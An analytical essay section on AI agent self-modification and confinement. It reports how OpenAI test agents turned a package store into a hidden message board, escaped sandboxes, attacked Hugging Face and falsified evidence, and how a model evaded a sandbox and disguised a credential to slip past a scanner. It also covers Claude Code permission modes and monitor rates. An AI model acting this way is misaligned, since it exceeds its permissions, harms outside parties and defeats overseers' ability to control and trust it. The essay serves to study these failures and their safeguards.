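A current agent is usually a language model run by a surrounding program. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works and change only in separate training. But the agent may be able to edit other files that affect its behaviour, such as notes for later sessions, instructions that the program loads at the start, and saved procedures called skills. Editing these files leads to emulation once the agent follows what it has written. If the program's code is on the same machine, the agent may be able to edit that too, which would be a rewrite.

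In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do but don't change its permissions. If the model added "you may edit any file" to CLAUDE.md, the program would still refuse the same edits as before. But the line could change how the model used the permissions it had, which was Qiaochu Yuan's point about simulated programs.

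How much the program refuses depends on the mode that the user selects. Anthropic documents several, including these:

| Mode | What happens to a proposed action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The program runs a fixed set of read-only commands, and asks the user before commands that can modify the system |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe |
| Don't ask | The program refuses any tool that the user hasn't approved in advance |
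| Bypass permissions | The program asks nothing, except before deleting the whole disk or the user's home folder |

The starting mode depends on the user's subscription, settings and organisation. Users can also forbid particular tools, and those rules apply in every mode, including bypass. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an option similar to Claude Code's auto mode, in which another model reviews any tool call that needs extra permissions.

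Claude Code gives extra protection to certain folders. These include .claude, where it keeps a project's settings, and folders such as .git and .husky, which can contain scripts that other software runs automatically. A text file saved in one of these folders could loosen a restriction or start a program later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never approves writes to protected folders on its own unless the user has made bypass mode available. But the protection depends on a folder's path, so it misses any other folder whose files a project's own scripts run.

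### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

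Fetching a package from the store was an approved option, but OpenAI did not intend it as a way for agents to communicate. During a training run in May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board. They used the credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. A filter that checked only whether an agent was allowed to use the store would have let every note through.

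Other steps did break rules the software was supposed to enforce. By late May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes it had identified, and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again. That same day they started another message board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

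METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents could create these folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and they copied four private code repositories.

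Many of the agents had a strong reason to look for a way to pass other than solving the task. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If none of the intended options can earn a passing score, even a detour that will probably fail has a higher expected value, as the email to the technician did in the laboratory.

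OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR reports that they had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success. However, they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their mistaken beliefs about one restriction therefore led them to break several others, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

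### Confinement, training and self-modification

Neither report describes an agent rewriting its own weights. In the incident, confinement failed, and agents reached other agents, machines and accounts by routes OpenAI had meant to close.

Some of these events resemble the other grades of self-modification. Messages on the board redirected agents whose weights hadn't changed, which is close to emulation, although other agents had written most of the text. The agent that started the main board shared its research with a newer agent, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the newer agent. METR calls this coordinator a designated successor, but OpenAI had started it, so the first agent handed over a project but did not build the agent that continued it.

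Training did change the weights, and the agents' choices affected those changes. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

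Under the rough division used earlier, this is learning, because a built-in rule made the updates. It still shows how an agent's choices can shape its later weights when it has no option to write to them. It also fits Langlois and Everitt's finding that, in their small worlds, training on total reward favoured policies that got round an override. OpenAI did not compare the run with one that withheld these rewards, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, but it comes from a far more capable system than theirs.

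The incident also bears on the narrow claim, which holds only if the filter stays in place. The store was part of the boundary around the agents, and they gained control of it. On 19 July, agents in another test took over machines in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI plans to add controls that stop a program from altering its own network boundaries, and several independent layers of protection. Independence matters because a single component, the store, had undermined both the isolation of agents from one another and the ban on internet access.

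People could have intervened earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate once it knew what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

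### Following the wrong instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case, involving a model built to work for long periods without supervision. One of its tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

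A planner that never read the contest's instructions, like the one in CaMeL, could not have gotten this step from them. But an agent has to read the rules to compete, so its designer would have to decide which rules it may follow as instructions and which it may use only as information.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 that built on its method. An option filter has to stop such an action before it happens, because the effects can continue through people and programs that the filter doesn't control.

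On another task, the same model tried to retrieve private solutions submitted by other systems. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and openly stated that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something that nobody would have approved. The earlier example of writing a file and later scheduling a job that runs it was also a sequence of this kind.

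OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews everything in a run so far and can stop the run. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the earlier ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

One of those misses is a small example of the successor route, because an agent subject to a filter started another agent with fewer restrictions. The model started a second Codex session with approval checks turned off, although it could have done the job with them on. OpenAI does not suggest that the model was trying to escape supervision, and the model may simply have picked a convenient setting.

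### From incidents to rates

One such incident refutes the claim that an agent with approved options can have only approved effects, but it does not show how often restrictions hold. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, the 700 that joined the attack would be about 2%. That rate cannot be generalized to other agents, because these agents influenced one another, so a single discovery could spread to hundreds of runs. They also worked with reduced safeguards, and many had tasks that nobody has solved.

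OpenAI has since tested its normal safeguards. In preliminary experiments, models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. This is encouraging, and much of the reduction may come from the instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave about seven, and a single agent started the main message board. But the safeguards might also prevent the board from forming, and then far fewer than seven would take part. The experiments don't show which outcome is more likely.

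We can't estimate a rate from METR's records either. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, so agents that tried some other route and failed are missing. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. METR did not investigate OpenAI's response or the earlier training incidents.

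Some agents also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, anyone reconstructing an incident from an agent's transcript needs a separate log that the agent can't edit.

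According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The answers would help predict whether a failure will recur. To estimate how often a restriction holds, researchers would also need to count the attempts it stopped and the ones it missed during ordinary work.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before it runs, which makes it an option filter in regular use. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Anthropic's figures do not include how many harmful actions the monitor allowed. The published rate would be almost the same whether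 it had missed ten or 21,000.

### Models that write code for the next models

Many of those agents help to develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, which measure quantity better than importance, and it covers only code merged for production. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more that include scripts and experiments.

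In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people.

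All these figures come from the company itself, which based the September measurements on internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which might let them check such figures.

People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic tested how well models choose research directions by asking them what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive direction. Its best model in April 2026 gave a better answer than the researcher 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that knew how the session had ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that a model can often improve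 on a known mistake, but they don't show that it generally chooses research directions better than people do.

Whether this loop counts as self-modification depends on which grade of self-modification is meant. A Claude model that edits Anthropic's code doesn't rewrite its own weights. If it changes the program it runs in and an engineer approves the change, that is indirect self-modification with a person's consent. Helping to build the next model is closer to producing a successor, since that model will take over much of its work. But Anthropic's staff decide whether to train the next model and what to train it for, so the current model doesn't initiate the training or set its successor's goals.

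The arrangement resembles Tim Tyler's circle of systems that improve one another, except that the circle includes people. The restriction that matters is therefore people's control over which code enters the codebase and which models the company trains.

That control depends on review, and Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them. If the author and the reviewer are similar models, they may also make some of the same mistakes.

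People see even less of the agents' day-to-day activity. A second monitoring system examines it afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.
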